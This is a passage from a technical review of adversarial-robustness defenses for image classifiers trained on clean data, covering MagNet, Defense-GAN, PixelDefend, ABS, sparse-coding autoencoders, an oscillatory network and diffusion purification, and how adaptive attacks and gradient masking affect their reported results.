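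That figure mostly reflects how often MagNet picked a different autoencoder from the one the attacker had used. Accuracy was essentially zero when it picked the same one and about 92.5% when it picked any of the others, and seven eighths of 92.5% is 81%. The test therefore shows that a perturbation designed to barely fool one autoencoder rarely fools another. Meng and Chen had argued that a real attacker would have to fool all the autoencoders at once, but they didn't test how hard that was.

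### How Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, ran that test. They kept to the grey-box rules, so their attacker knew the classifier and the design of MagNet but not the defender's weights. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for one perturbation that would get past all of them:

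$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2+c\sum_j\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(R_j(x'))_i-Z(R_j(x'))_t,\,-\kappa\Big)+d\sum_j\max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big)$$

Here $R_j$ is a reformer, $Z$ gives the classifier's raw scores and $t$ is the wrong class the attacker wants. The middle term is smallest when $t$ scores higher than every other class by a margin of $\kappa$ after every reformer. In the last term, $D_j$ is the quantity a detector measures and $\tau_j$ is that detector's threshold, so the term is zero when no detector would reject the image. A binary search sets the weights $c$ and $d$.

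Carlini and Wagner used a margin of 1 and made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%. Both choices made the perturbations more likely to also work against unseen autoencoders. They then tested the resulting images on a separate MagNet with 16 autoencoders.

The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images, each time producing a wrong class picked at random in advance. MagNet raised the average L2 distortion the attacker needed from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. But 0.45 is within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5, and an attacker who accepted any wrong class would need less distortion.

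MagNet thus kept about 81% accuracy in one test and none in the other, although the attackers had almost the same knowledge. The difference was how much effort went into the attack. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone claiming grey-box robustness at least attack a copy of the defense, since an attacker without the exact weights can still train substitutes.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* that an attacker doesn't need even that much knowledge. They made adversarial examples using only the undefended classifier, as in Meng and Chen's most favorable test, but measured distortion by L1, the sum of the absolute changes, instead of L2. These examples easily got past MagNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This result is direct evidence against the claim that training without adversarial examples makes the defense independent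 of the attack.

### Defense-GAN's search for a clean image

An autoencoder computes its reconstruction in a single pass, and the attacker can easily differentiate it. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced it with a search. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator $G$ learns to turn random codes into images while a second network learns to tell those images from real ones. After training on clean images only, the defense keeps the generator and looks for the code whose image is closest to the input:

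$$z^*=\arg\min_z\ \lVert G(z)-x\rVert_2^2$$

The classifier then labels $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. Because the problem has many local minima, the defense runs a fixed number of gradient descent steps from several random starting codes. Samangouei and colleagues relied on the manifold argument and expected clean accuracy to drop very little, because a well-trained generator can reproduce almost any clean image.

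Samangouei and colleagues tested the defense on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothes, and reported that it was consistently effective against black-box and white-box attacks. Their white-box attacker nominally knew everything, including the random starting codes in one version, but two of the three white-box attacks took only a single gradient step. They also listed as an advantage that the search makes gradient attacks difficult, which is close to a description of gradient masking.

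Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN by searching over the generator's input codes instead of over images. Differentiating through all the steps of a purifier $g$ that projects images onto a manifold may give a useless gradient. The attacker can instead write the image as $x=h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images on the manifold. A perfect projection doesn't change these images, so $g(h(z))=h(z)$, and the attacker needs only the gradient of $f(h(z))$, where $f$ is the classifier, and can skip the purifier. For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the generator, and the attack looks for a code $z$ whose image is close to the original but gets the wrong label.

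This attack finds adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, and Athalye and colleagues conclude that the principle behind Defense-GAN gives 0% accuracy. The real defense does better because its search is imperfect and may return a different image even when the generator can produce the input exactly. They therefore used a second attack, with BPDA, which left 55% accuracy on MNIST, and this was the defense they counted as only partially broken. A better search would make Defense-GAN better at purifying images but also easier to attack. The 55% is poor evidence for the manifold argument because it depends on the projection failing to do what the argument requires.

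### PixelDefend and its likelihood model

Autoencoders and GANs don't directly give the probability of an image. *PixelDefend* (2017) proposes a defense built on a model that does. PixelCNN goes through an image in a fixed order and predicts each channel value from the ones before it, as a probability for each of the 256 possible levels. Multiplying the predictions together gives the probability of the whole image:

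$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The designers trained PixelCNN on clean images only and argued that adversarial examples lie where this probability is low. To purify an image, PixelDefend looks for a more probable one nearby:

$$\max_{x'}\ p(x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

Solving this exactly is impractical, so the defense works greedily, setting each value in turn to the most probable level within the limit. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* compares the method to MagNet, except that one model serves as both detector and reformer, because it can also reject images to which it assigns a low probability.

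PixelDefend claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at L-infinity 8/255 for its defense combined with an ordinary classifier. It described an attack on the whole system as infeasible because the attack would have to differentiate through thousands of sequential predictions. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid computing those derivatives, and accuracy fell to 9%.

In the same evaluation and at the same budget, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy. PixelDefend had seemed about equally good before the adaptive attack. Adding it to an adversarially trained classifier did not make the classifier more robust.

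### A separate VAE for each class

MagNet, Defense-GAN, PixelDefend and most VAE purifiers pass the purified image to an ordinary classifier, which remains as fragile as before. One VAE purifier, PuVAE, which Hwang, Park and colleagues proposed in 2019, reconstructs the input once for each class and gives the classifier the reconstruction closest to the input. Using class labels avoids some of the problems with gaps between classes that Jang and colleagues described, but an attacker can still look for a reconstruction that the classifier gets wrong.

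*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) replaces the ordinary classifier with analysis by synthesis (ABS), which trains a separate VAE on the clean images of each class. To classify an image, ABS searches each VAE for the code that best explains the image, then chooses the class whose VAE explains it best. Training uses labels but no adversarial examples.

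The advantage of this design is easiest to see if the score is just the distance to the nearest image that each class's decoder $G_y$ can produce (the real score also includes a KL term for the code):

$$m_y(x)=\min_z\ \lVert x-G_y(z)\rVert_2$$

By the triangle inequality, moving $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ changes the distance $m_y(x)$ by at most $\epsilon$ for every class $y$. An attacker can therefore shrink the gap between the distance to the true class and the distance to another class by at most $2\epsilon$. If the nearest output for the true class is 2 away and the nearest for any other class is 5 away, the gap is 3, so no perturbation with an L2 size below 1.5 can change the answer. A purifier followed by a neural classifier has no such guarantee, because a tiny change in the purified image may change the label. The guarantee assumes that the search over codes finds the true minimum,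 which gradient descent may not do.

Schott and colleagues attacked their model with gradient methods, examples transferred from other models, methods that use only the model's outputs, and an attack designed around its structure. They reported the best robustness on MNIST at the time across L-infinity, L2 and L0 (the number of changed pixels). Most of the adversarial examples also looked ambiguous to people, between the original digit and the wrong one. They found that Mądry and colleagues' network, adversarially trained under L-infinity, was less robust than an undefended network under L0 and still easy to fool under L2.

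This is the strongest result for clean-only training on MNIST, and unlike the others in this section, its testing included attacks built for the defense. It also confirms that adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of perturbation used in training. But MNIST is unusually easy because its pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding them removes many L-infinity perturbations, and because an image of a digit contains little information besides its class.

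Attempts to extend the approach have had mixed results. Ju and Wagner (2020), in *E-ABS*, found that ABS fails on harder datasets. Their improved version was more robust than adversarial training on photographs of house numbers and traffic signs, which are more varied than MNIST but still consist of simple, centered symbols. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, trained robust models of this general kind on MNIST, but the robustness disappeared completely on CIFAR-10. This is probably because most of a photograph's score depends on background, texture and lighting rather than on its class, so the scores for different classes are close together and a small perturbation can reverse their order.

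### The same autoencoder under two attackers

Kim and colleagues also tested their autoencoder against adversarial examples transferred from a substitute model with the same architecture. The table gives accuracy under PGD, in percent, for both this attack and the white-box one.

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | White-box, bare | White-box, with autoencoder | Transfer, bare | Transfer, with autoencoder |
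|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 20/255 | 30.63 | 71.24 | 88.20 | 95.60 |
| MNIST, 80/255 | 0.00 | 2.45 | 1.11 | 71.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 5/255 | 2.58 | 5.14 | 42.80 | 66.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 10/255 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 18.28 | 44.91 |

On CIFAR-10 at 5/255, the autoencoder appears to add almost 24 percentage points of accuracy if the attacker uses a substitute model, but fewer than three if the attacker has the real weights. Reporting only the transfer results, in the right half of the table, would make the autoencoder look like a useful defense. Carlini and Wagner's results suggest that the transfer accuracy would fall if the attacker used many substitutes.

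Kim and colleagues conclude that autoencoders have some inherent robustness that doesn't come from gradient masking. They argue that because autoencoders are trained without class labels, their features are less sensitive to perturbations aimed at the class. White-box attacks always did more damage than transferred ones, which supports their conclusion because gradient masking often reverses that order.

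Other results in the same paper make the MNIST gain look less reliable. DeepFool, which keeps moving an image toward the nearest decision boundary with no fixed budget, left the bare MNIST classifier with 0.88% accuracy but the combined system with 37.67%. Athalye and colleagues list the failure of an attack without a budget as a symptom of masking. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool left the bare classifier with 8.20% accuracy and the combined system with 9.40%, which doesn't suggest masking but also shows hardly any robustness.

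Putting the autoencoder in front of a classifier trained on PGD examples raised robust accuracy on MNIST but lowered it on CIFAR-10. Anyone adding an autoencoder to an adversarially trained network for extra protection should therefore test the combination first.

### Detectors tested on unaware attackers

Later detectors keep MagNet's basic idea, and many also keep its most favorable threat model. The detector in *Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses a small autoencoder to measure the reconstruction error and the change in the classifier's prediction for each image. An outlier detector fitted to clean images then rejects images with an unusual pair of values. In the paper's tests, PGD examples stood out by their reconstruction error and Carlini-Wagner examples by the change in prediction, which supports Meng and Chen's reasons for using both.

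On CIFAR-10, the detector caught an average of 95.57% of adversarial examples, while MagNet caught 7.19%. But the detector also rejected 10% of clean images, compared with 0.77% for MagNet, and the comparison left out MagNet's reformer, the part meant for small perturbations. On ImageNet, the detector caught every example from the one-step attack at the larger budgets, but only 78% of the images it rejected were adversarial. If the test set had as many clean images as attacked ones, which fits the description, it rejected about 28% of the clean images. In all these tests the attacker knew the classifier but didn't know about the detector, so the results don't show how the detector would do against an attacker who tried to keep both of the detector's measurements in the normal range.

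In *Adversarial Detection by Latent Style Transformations*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020) directly compared adversarial training with a detector that uses only clean images. They encode an image into the latent space of StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces realistic high-resolution images, and shift the resulting code to create edited copies, such as the same face with a slightly different smile. The detector rejects the image if the classifier labels too many copies differently from the original. They set the threshold for rejection using clean images alone.

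The detector recognized around 99% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 90.16% on face images, against 18% and 11.87% for adversarial training. Most of this gap came from the weakness of the baseline, which was trained using only FGSM, a method that takes a single gradient step. PGD training had been available since 2017, and Wang and colleagues used PGD to train another version of their detector. When they assumed enough computing power to generate many adversarial examples, the baseline reached 97.01% on MNIST and 86.21% on faces, against 99.43% and 92.16% for the detector.

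The attacker in this comparison was also unaware of the detector. In white-box tests, Wang and colleagues reported detecting more than 80% of adversarial examples on faces while wrongly rejecting fewer than 20% of clean images. However, they used versions of the detector trained on adversarial examples, so the results don't measure how well the clean-only version works. They attribute part of the robustness to randomness that breaks the connection between the edited copies and the gradient. Such randomness may only hide the gradient from the attacker, and the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke had often relied on it.

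### A denoiser tested on noise

*Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has a more basic problem, which is that its attack does not use the model. Song, Kim and colleagues trained a very small autoencoder on clean photographs of vehicles and put it in front of YOLOv5, a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them. They perturbed 999 test images with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern used in computer graphics to imitate natural textures. They used one fixed noise setting and did not adjust it to the detector or the autoencoder.

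The performance measure was mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when labels are correct and boxes are well placed. The noise lowered mAP from 0.289 to 0.164, and the autoencoder raised it to 0.170, recovering about 5% of the loss. Under a looser standard, which requires a box to overlap the true one by at least half, the autoencoder raised the score from 0.278 to 0.308. Under a stricter standard, it lowered the score from 0.168 to 0.160, probably because reconstruction blurred the edges of objects.

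Song and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither gradient-based attacks nor an attacker who knew about the autoencoder. An attacker who optimized the perturbation could only do better than one using a fixed pattern, so even the small recovery is an optimistic estimate. They also didn't report how the autoencoder affects detection on clean photographs, so it is impossible to tell whether it would be worth using even against this noise.

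## A sparse-coding autoencoder compared with adversarial training

Unlike the designers of most of the detectors above, Bakiskan and colleagues built attacks specifically against their own defense, which was trained only on clean images. They also used the same classifier architecture for their adversarial-training baselines, so their 2020 study compares the two approaches fairly directly.

### The encoder

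The encoder works on small patches of the image. For CIFAR-10, a patch is 4 by 4 pixels with three color channels, or 48 numbers, and neighboring patches overlap by half, so each image has 225 of them. The designers first learn a dictionary of 500 typical patterns, called atoms, from patches $x_i$ of clean training images:

$$\min_{D,\{\alpha_i\}}\ \sum_i\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x_i-D\alpha_i\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\alpha_i\rVert_1\right),\qquad \lVert d_l\rVert_2=1$$

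The columns $d_l$ of $D$ are the atoms, and $\alpha_i$ gives the amount of each atom in patch $i$. The L1 penalty favors descriptions that use only a few atoms, which is why the method is called sparse coding. This step uses no labels.

To encode a new image, the defense computes the inner product of each patch with every atom. It then reduces the resulting 500 coefficients in three steps:

1. It keeps the $T=50$ coefficients with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero.
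2. It sets each of those 50 to zero with probability $p=0.95$, which leaves 2.5 on average. Networks normally use this kind of random dropout only in training, but here it also runs on every test image.
3. It replaces each remaining coefficient with $+\lVert d_l\rVert_1$ or $-\lVert d_l\rVert_1$, depending on its sign, or with zero if it is below a threshold. This is ternary quantization, because only three values are possible.

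Dropout makes it harder for an attacker to benefit from changing which coefficients are in the top 50. A coefficient that the attacker pushes into that group has only a 1 in 20 chance of being kept, and the rest of the network has learned to work with most of the coefficients missing.

A decoder with three convolutional layers turns the code back into an array the size of the original image, and an ordinary ResNet-32 classifier labels that array. In the main design, the decoder and classifier are trained together on labeled clean images, so the decoder's output doesn't have to look like the input. The defense encodes each image ten times and averages the predicted probabilities, which raises accuracy on clean images by up to five percentage points.

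### How the threshold limits the attacker

The threshold comes from Hölder's inequality. If an attacker adds a perturbation $e$ that changes no value by more than $\epsilon$, the coefficient for atom $d$ changes by

$$|d\cdot(x+e)-d\cdot x|=|d\cdot e|\le\sum_i|d_i|\,|e_i|\le\epsilon\,\lVert d\rVert_1$$

The defense sets the threshold at $\beta$ times this maximum shift, with $\beta=3$. A 48-number atom with an L2 norm of 1 has an L1 norm of at most $\sqrt{48}\approx 6.93$, which it reaches when all its entries have the same magnitude. With $\epsilon=8/255\approx 0.0314$, the attacker can shift a coefficient by at most 0.217, so the threshold is at most 0.65.

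To change a positive entry of the code to a negative one, an attacker would have to move the coefficient from above $0.65$ to below $-0.65$, which is six times the largest possible shift. The attacker can therefore only turn entries on or off. Even for an atom with the largest L1 norm, the attacker can move a coefficient across the threshold only if its clean absolute value is between about 0.43 and 0.87. Outside that range, an entry can change only if its coefficient enters or leaves the top 50.

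A linear projection passes on every change in the directions it preserves, whereas quantization can remove small changes even in directions along which clean images vary. However, a tiny change may make a coefficient close to the threshold jump between zero and its full value.

An earlier defense by the same group tried to keep coefficients away from the thresholds. In his dissertation, *Structural Defense Techniques in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Bakiskan (2022) proves that quantization removes a bounded perturbation completely if the coefficients form clusters more than $2\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ apart, where $w$ is the filter that produces them. Training could only approximate this separation. Under PGD, the defense kept 70.8% accuracy on MNIST and 44.5% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 86.7% and 74.1% for adversarial training. It did not scale to CIFAR-10, where most coefficients stayed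 too close to the thresholds. The group developed the sparse-coding defense to address this problem.

### The attack that changed the result

Quantization has no useful gradient, so Bakiskan and colleagues' white-box attack used BPDA, replacing the quantizer's derivative with that of a smooth curve. Because dropout is random, the attack also used EOT, averaging gradients over 40 random encodings at each of 20 PGD steps. On CIFAR-10 at L-infinity 8/255, the defense kept 61.28% accuracy, down from 80.06% on clean images. A PGD-trained network kept 42.05% under the strongest attack against it, so the defense trained only on clean images seemed to be 19 percentage points more accurate under attack.

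A better attack keeps the defense's encoder but trains a substitute decoder, without labels, to reconstruct the image, and adds a new classifier after it. Because this substitute autoencoder's output resembles its input, the attacker can approximate its derivative with that of the identity function. Adversarial examples made against this copy reduced the real defense's accuracy to 39.53%. Applying the same approximation directly to the real defense left its accuracy at 79.48%, because its decoder does not reconstruct the image.

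Adversarial examples made against an ordinary adversarially trained classifier, without using the autoencoder, reduced accuracy to 57.76%, compared with 61.28% under the white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one as a symptom of gradient masking. The 61.28% therefore mostly reflects how hard the gradient is to follow.

The table gives each defense's accuracy (%) under the strongest attack reported in Bakiskan and colleagues' main comparison. TRADES is a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy. R+FGSM is a form that uses less computation and takes one attack step from a random start.

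| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93.10 | 0.00 |
| PGD training | 79.41 | 42.05 |
| R+FGSM training | 80.86 | 42.42 |
| TRADES | 75.17 | 45.79 |
| Sparse-coding defense | 80.06 | 39.53 |

The sparse-coding defense comes close to PGD training without using adversarial examples, a much better result than plain autoencoders have achieved on CIFAR-10. But R+FGSM training beat it on both clean accuracy and robustness. TRADES was over six points more robust, but its clean accuracy was about five points lower.

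The attacks were also unequal. The baselines faced 100 PGD steps from each of 50 starting points, while the sparse-coding defense faced 20 steps from one. Bakiskan and colleagues justified this by the computation required, since each gradient through their defense takes 5.4 times as much and each step needs 40 gradients. The total computation is similar, but a real attacker has no reason to use the same amount against every defense. Increasing the steps to 100, the encodings to 100 or the starting points to 10, one at a time, lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Bakiskan and colleagues didn't report a test that increased all three together.

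Learning the CIFAR-10 dictionary took 0.2 hours on a 40-core processor. On a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, training took 1.2 hours for the decoder and 1.5 hours for the classifier. Bakiskan and colleagues gave no training times for the baselines, so their study doesn't show how much time the defense saves.

### What each part contributes

Bakiskan and colleagues also removed parts of the encoder one at a time and retrained the rest. The figures are percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget.

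| Version | Clean | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defense | 80.06 | 61.28 | 39.53 |
| Without threshold and quantization | 81.68 | 38.48 | 37.95 |
| Without dropout | 76.93 | 76.61 | 34.68 |
| Without top-50 selection | 65.72 | 23.35 | 29.95 |

Quantization adds less than two points of robustness when each version faces its worst attack, although it appears to add almost 23 under the white-box attack. Most of that apparent benefit probably came from gradient masking, despite the guarantee from Hölder's inequality. Without dropout, the white-box attack barely worked, but the transfer attack reduced accuracy to 34.68%. Selecting the largest coefficients made the biggest difference to both clean and robust accuracy.

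The number of coefficients left after dropout mattered more than the dropout rate. Keeping five coefficients and dropping half of them gave 85.26% accuracy on clean images and 38.63% under the transfer attack. The main design was five points less accurate on clean images and less than one point more accurate under the attack.

The most informative variant for comparing the two families of defense trains the decoder without labels, on reconstruction alone, and then trains the classifier. Its clean accuracy was 80.03%, nearly the same as the main design's, but its robust accuracy fell to 30.01%. Neither version was trained on adversarial examples, so this comparison isolates the effect of training the decoder with labels. On these figures, training the decoder with labels accounts for 9.5 of the 12 points of robust accuracy separating the reconstruction version from PGD training.

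The true effect of labels may be smaller than 9.5 points, because the attack on the version trained with labels may be weaker. An attacker must go through a substitute to attack that version, whereas they can treat the reconstructing autoencoder as the identity function and attack it directly.

Simpler designs had almost no robustness. Under the white-box attack, a conventional sparse autoencoder trained with labels had 0.06% accuracy, and a classifier with heavy dropout had 0.08%. Bakiskan and colleagues also tried blurring the images, because their encoder loses fine detail too, but accuracy was 0%.

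### Imagenette and the claim to scale

Imagenette is a subset of ImageNet with ten classes, 9,469 training images and 3,925 validation images. Bakiskan and colleagues cropped the images to 160 by 160 pixels and used patches of 8 by 8 pixels, a dictionary of 1,000 atoms and a different classifier, EfficientNet-B0. Learning the dictionary took 0.8 hours, and training the decoder and classifier took three and four hours. The table shows accuracy in percent, with L-infinity budgets for the attacked images.

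| Imagenette | No defense | PGD training | TRADES | Sparse-coding defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.35 | 80.97 | 80.08 | 79.36 |
| Attacked, 2/255 | 11.44 | 75.31 | 75.67 | 76.03 |
| Attacked, 4/255 | 0.28 | 68.81 | 70.75 | 72.81 |
| Attacked, 8/255 | 0.00 | 53.32 | 59.46 | 65.45 |

The defense trained only on clean images was the most robust at every attack budget, and its lead grew with the budget. Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues conclude in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, the 2021 conference version of the study, that the approach scales to larger images. They describe its CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack as slightly worse than that of adversarial training.

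The Imagenette result supports the claim that the defense works on larger images, but not that it would work on ImageNet as a whole. The encoder processes each patch separately, so a larger image mainly means more patches. ImageNet's thousand classes would be a harder test, because many differ only in details that the encoder may discard. Even with Imagenette's ten easily distinguished classes, the defense lowers clean accuracy by ten points.

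The small training set may also have weakened the baselines' results. Adversarial training tends to need a lot of data, and Imagenette has fewer than a fifth as many training images as CIFAR-10. Bakiskan and colleagues suggested this as a possible reason for adversarial training's weaker results. A comparison on the full ImageNet training set could give different results.

The attacks were also weaker than on CIFAR-10. The baselines faced only 20 PGD steps from one starting point, and the strongest attack on the defense was again a transfer from the copy with a reconstructing decoder. All the robust accuracies may therefore be too high, and we can't tell by how much for each defense. The evaluation did not include AutoAttack, although its version for randomized defenses was available by then. RobustBench's 2021 rules would exclude this defense because it is random and quantizes its coefficients.

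### The follow-ups

Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, removed dropout and kept the 15 largest coefficients in each patch. The defense became deterministic and therefore easier to test. They attacked all the defenses with 40 PGD steps from 100 starting points, with these results on CIFAR-10 in percent:

| Defense | Clean | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.6 | L1 30 |
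|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 79.41 | 43.27 | 52.09 | 19.98 |
| TRADES | 75.17 | 45.79 | 51.35 | 21.15 |
| Sparse coding, 15 coefficients | 85.45 | 37.33 | 60.47 | 47.13 |

The defense clearly outperforms the baselines in clean accuracy and against L2 and L1 perturbations. The baselines were trained only on L-infinity perturbations and did worse against other kinds, as Schott and colleagues had found on MNIST. Bakiskan and colleagues argue that sparse coding is more general because every attack has to work by switching entries of the code on or off. This is the best argument for the defense, provided that the L2 and L1 attacks were about as good at finding its weaknesses as those of the baselines.

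A PGD attack with 1,000 steps from one starting point reduced the 2021 defense's accuracy to 57.13%, while 40 steps from each of 100 starting points reduced it to 38.43%. Trying new starting points helped the attack far more than following the gradient for longer, which suggests that the gradient is a poor guide to finding adversarial examples. ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by changing one pixel at a time, succeeded on only 7% of images. Bakiskan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that the defense is secure, because the encoder barely responds to single-pixel changes.

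The extra starting points also lowered an earlier result. In the 2020 study, a version that kept only the largest coefficient and used no dropout scored 65.82% under the white-box attack. Essentially the same design scored 34.89% in 2021 with 100 starting points, which is lower than the earlier 39.42% under the transfer attack. The 39.53% for the main 2020 design may also be too high, since it came from a single starting point and the same test with ten starting points barely explored the alternatives.

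The group's next defense, described in *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations* (Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow, 2022), applied similar ideas inside the classifier by training its early layers to strengthen their largest responses and weaken the rest. Accuracy under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 rose from 26.6% to 64.0%. Under AutoAttack at 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, it rose only from 10.4% to 21.5%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 87.3%. As with the linear autoencoder, resistance to random noise did not reliably predict resistance to adversarial perturbations.

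No independent group appears to have published a new test of the sparse-coding defense, so all its reported robust accuracies come from its designers. In his dissertation, Bakiskan repeated the claim about larger images but wrote that adversarial training and its variants had held up over time.

### An oscillatory network from 2026

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) made a much higher claim for training on clean images. It reported that Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL) had 86.81% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.63% robust accuracy at L-infinity 8/255. OPL does not purify the image, and the paper attributes its robustness to the classifier's architecture and the way it learns.

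The architecture comes from Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*. Each neuron holds a vector of length 1 instead of a single number. In OPL the vectors have two dimensions, so each one is a direction on a circle. The network repeatedly updates every vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ using the image and the neighboring vectors:

$$\mathbf{x}_i\leftarrow\Pi\Big(\mathbf{x}_i+\gamma\Big[\Omega_i\mathbf{x}_i+\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathbf{x}_i}\Big(\mathbf{y}_i+\sum_j J_{ij}\,\mathbf{x}_j\Big)\Big]\Big)$$

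Here $\Omega_i$ rotates the vector, $\mathbf{y}_i$ carries information from the image, and the learned weights $J_{ij}$ determine how strongly neighbors pull on it. The projection removes the part of the pull that would only change the vector's length. The step size is $\gamma$, and $\Pi$ rescales the result to length 1. If a perturbation disturbs a few vectors, their neighbors may pull them back into alignment.

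OPL first trains the oscillatory network without labels to predict its representation of one altered copy of an image from another copy. It then trains the network on labeled clean images. Without the first stage, the oscillatory network reached 64.98% robust accuracy, while a standard ResNet-50 stayed below 1% with or without that stage.

Habibi and colleagues started the vectors in random directions, so they used AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses, with gradients averaged over 20 runs. This version contains only the two PGD attacks, without FAB or Square Attack. In separate tests, accuracy was 81.81% under Square Attack and 76.10% under ordinary PGD with 100 steps and five restarts.

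A transfer attack lowered accuracy more than any of these. Adversarial examples made against an undefended ResNet-50 reduced OPL's accuracy to 70.59%, although the attacker used no knowledge of OPL. With an L2 budget of 0.5, transferred examples were also more effective than white-box PGD, reducing accuracy to 78.52% compared with 82.11%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger adaptive attack may lower accuracy further. The headline figure should therefore be at most 70.59%, and gradient masking is a serious possibility.

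The predictive training stage looks especially doubtful because it raised accuracy by 11.65 points under AutoAttack but by only 3.54 points under the transfer attack. The sparse-coding defense showed the same warning sign. A generic transfer attack lowered its accuracy more than the white-box attack did, and a transfer attack designed for it then lowered it by another 18 points. Habibi and colleagues did not report a transfer attack designed for OPL.

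OPL's robustness also depends heavily on its settings. Changing the vectors from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but reduced robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions let perturbations escape the pull of neighboring vectors. The two-dimensional version may instead just hide its gradients better. Transfer attacks on both versions would help distinguish these explanations, since transferred examples don't depend on the target's gradients, but the paper includes them only for the two-dimensional version.

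A version with fixed starting directions scored 76.81%. Because it is deterministic, researchers could test it with the full AutoAttack set, as they do with adversarially trained networks. The best of those networks score around 74% to 75% in Habibi and colleagues' comparison, which uses different attacks for the two approaches. They estimate that training OPL took about 1/358 of the computation used for one of those leading networks.

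Five independently trained copies of the main model gave similar results, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. However, two runs in the paper's wider search had identical settings but robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Habibi and colleagues tested OPL only on CIFAR-sized images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.44%.

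## Diffusion models as denoising defenses

A denoising autoencoder learns to remove random noise of one strength. A diffusion model learns the same task at many strengths, from noise too faint to see up to noise that hides the picture completely. Each training step mixes a clean image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and adjusts a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise from the mixture:

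$$\mathbb{E}_{x_0,t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;t)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 at $t=0$ to almost 0 at the highest noise level. A network that predicts the noise can be used to remove it, and its prediction also gives the score, which is the gradient of the log density. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. A purifier starts partway through this process, from a noisy copy of the image to be classified. Under the distinction in *PurSAMERE*, such a purifier mainly moves the image toward regions where clean data are denser.

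### How DiffPure works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built a purifier called DiffPure from existing diffusion models. It processes each image $x_a$ in three steps:

1. It adds noise up to a chosen level $t^*$, on a scale from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise), so that $x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$.
2. It runs the reverse process from $t^*$ back to 0. At each small step, it moves the image in the direction of the estimated score and adds a little fresh noise.
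3. It passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

The added noise is meant to mask the perturbation, and the reverse process then rebuilds a clean image. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set $t^*=0.1$. With the usual noise schedule, this makes $\alpha(t^*)$ about 0.90 and gives the noise a standard deviation of about 0.32 on the $-1$ to 1 scale that diffusion models use for pixels. A perturbation of 8/255 is only 0.06 on that scale, so the noise's standard deviation is about five times the size of the perturbation in any single channel value.

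Comparing the perturbation with the noise one value at a time makes the defense look stronger than it is, because the attacker chooses all 3,072 changes together. A perturbation that uses the full budget everywhere has an L2 size of about 3.3 after step 1, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32 along that direction. The perturbation is therefore about ten standard deviations long, and adding noise doesn't hide it. It survives if the denoiser treats it as part of the picture rather than as noise.

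### Choosing the noise level

Nie and colleagues proved that the noise brings clean and attacked images closer together. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the distributions of clean and attacked images after noise up to level $t$, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\,D_{KL}(p_t\,\Vert\,q_t)\le 0$$

The divergence keeps shrinking as long as the distributions differ, and with enough noise they become the same because nothing remains of either image. But the theorem gives no rate, so it doesn't show that $t^*=0.1$ is enough.

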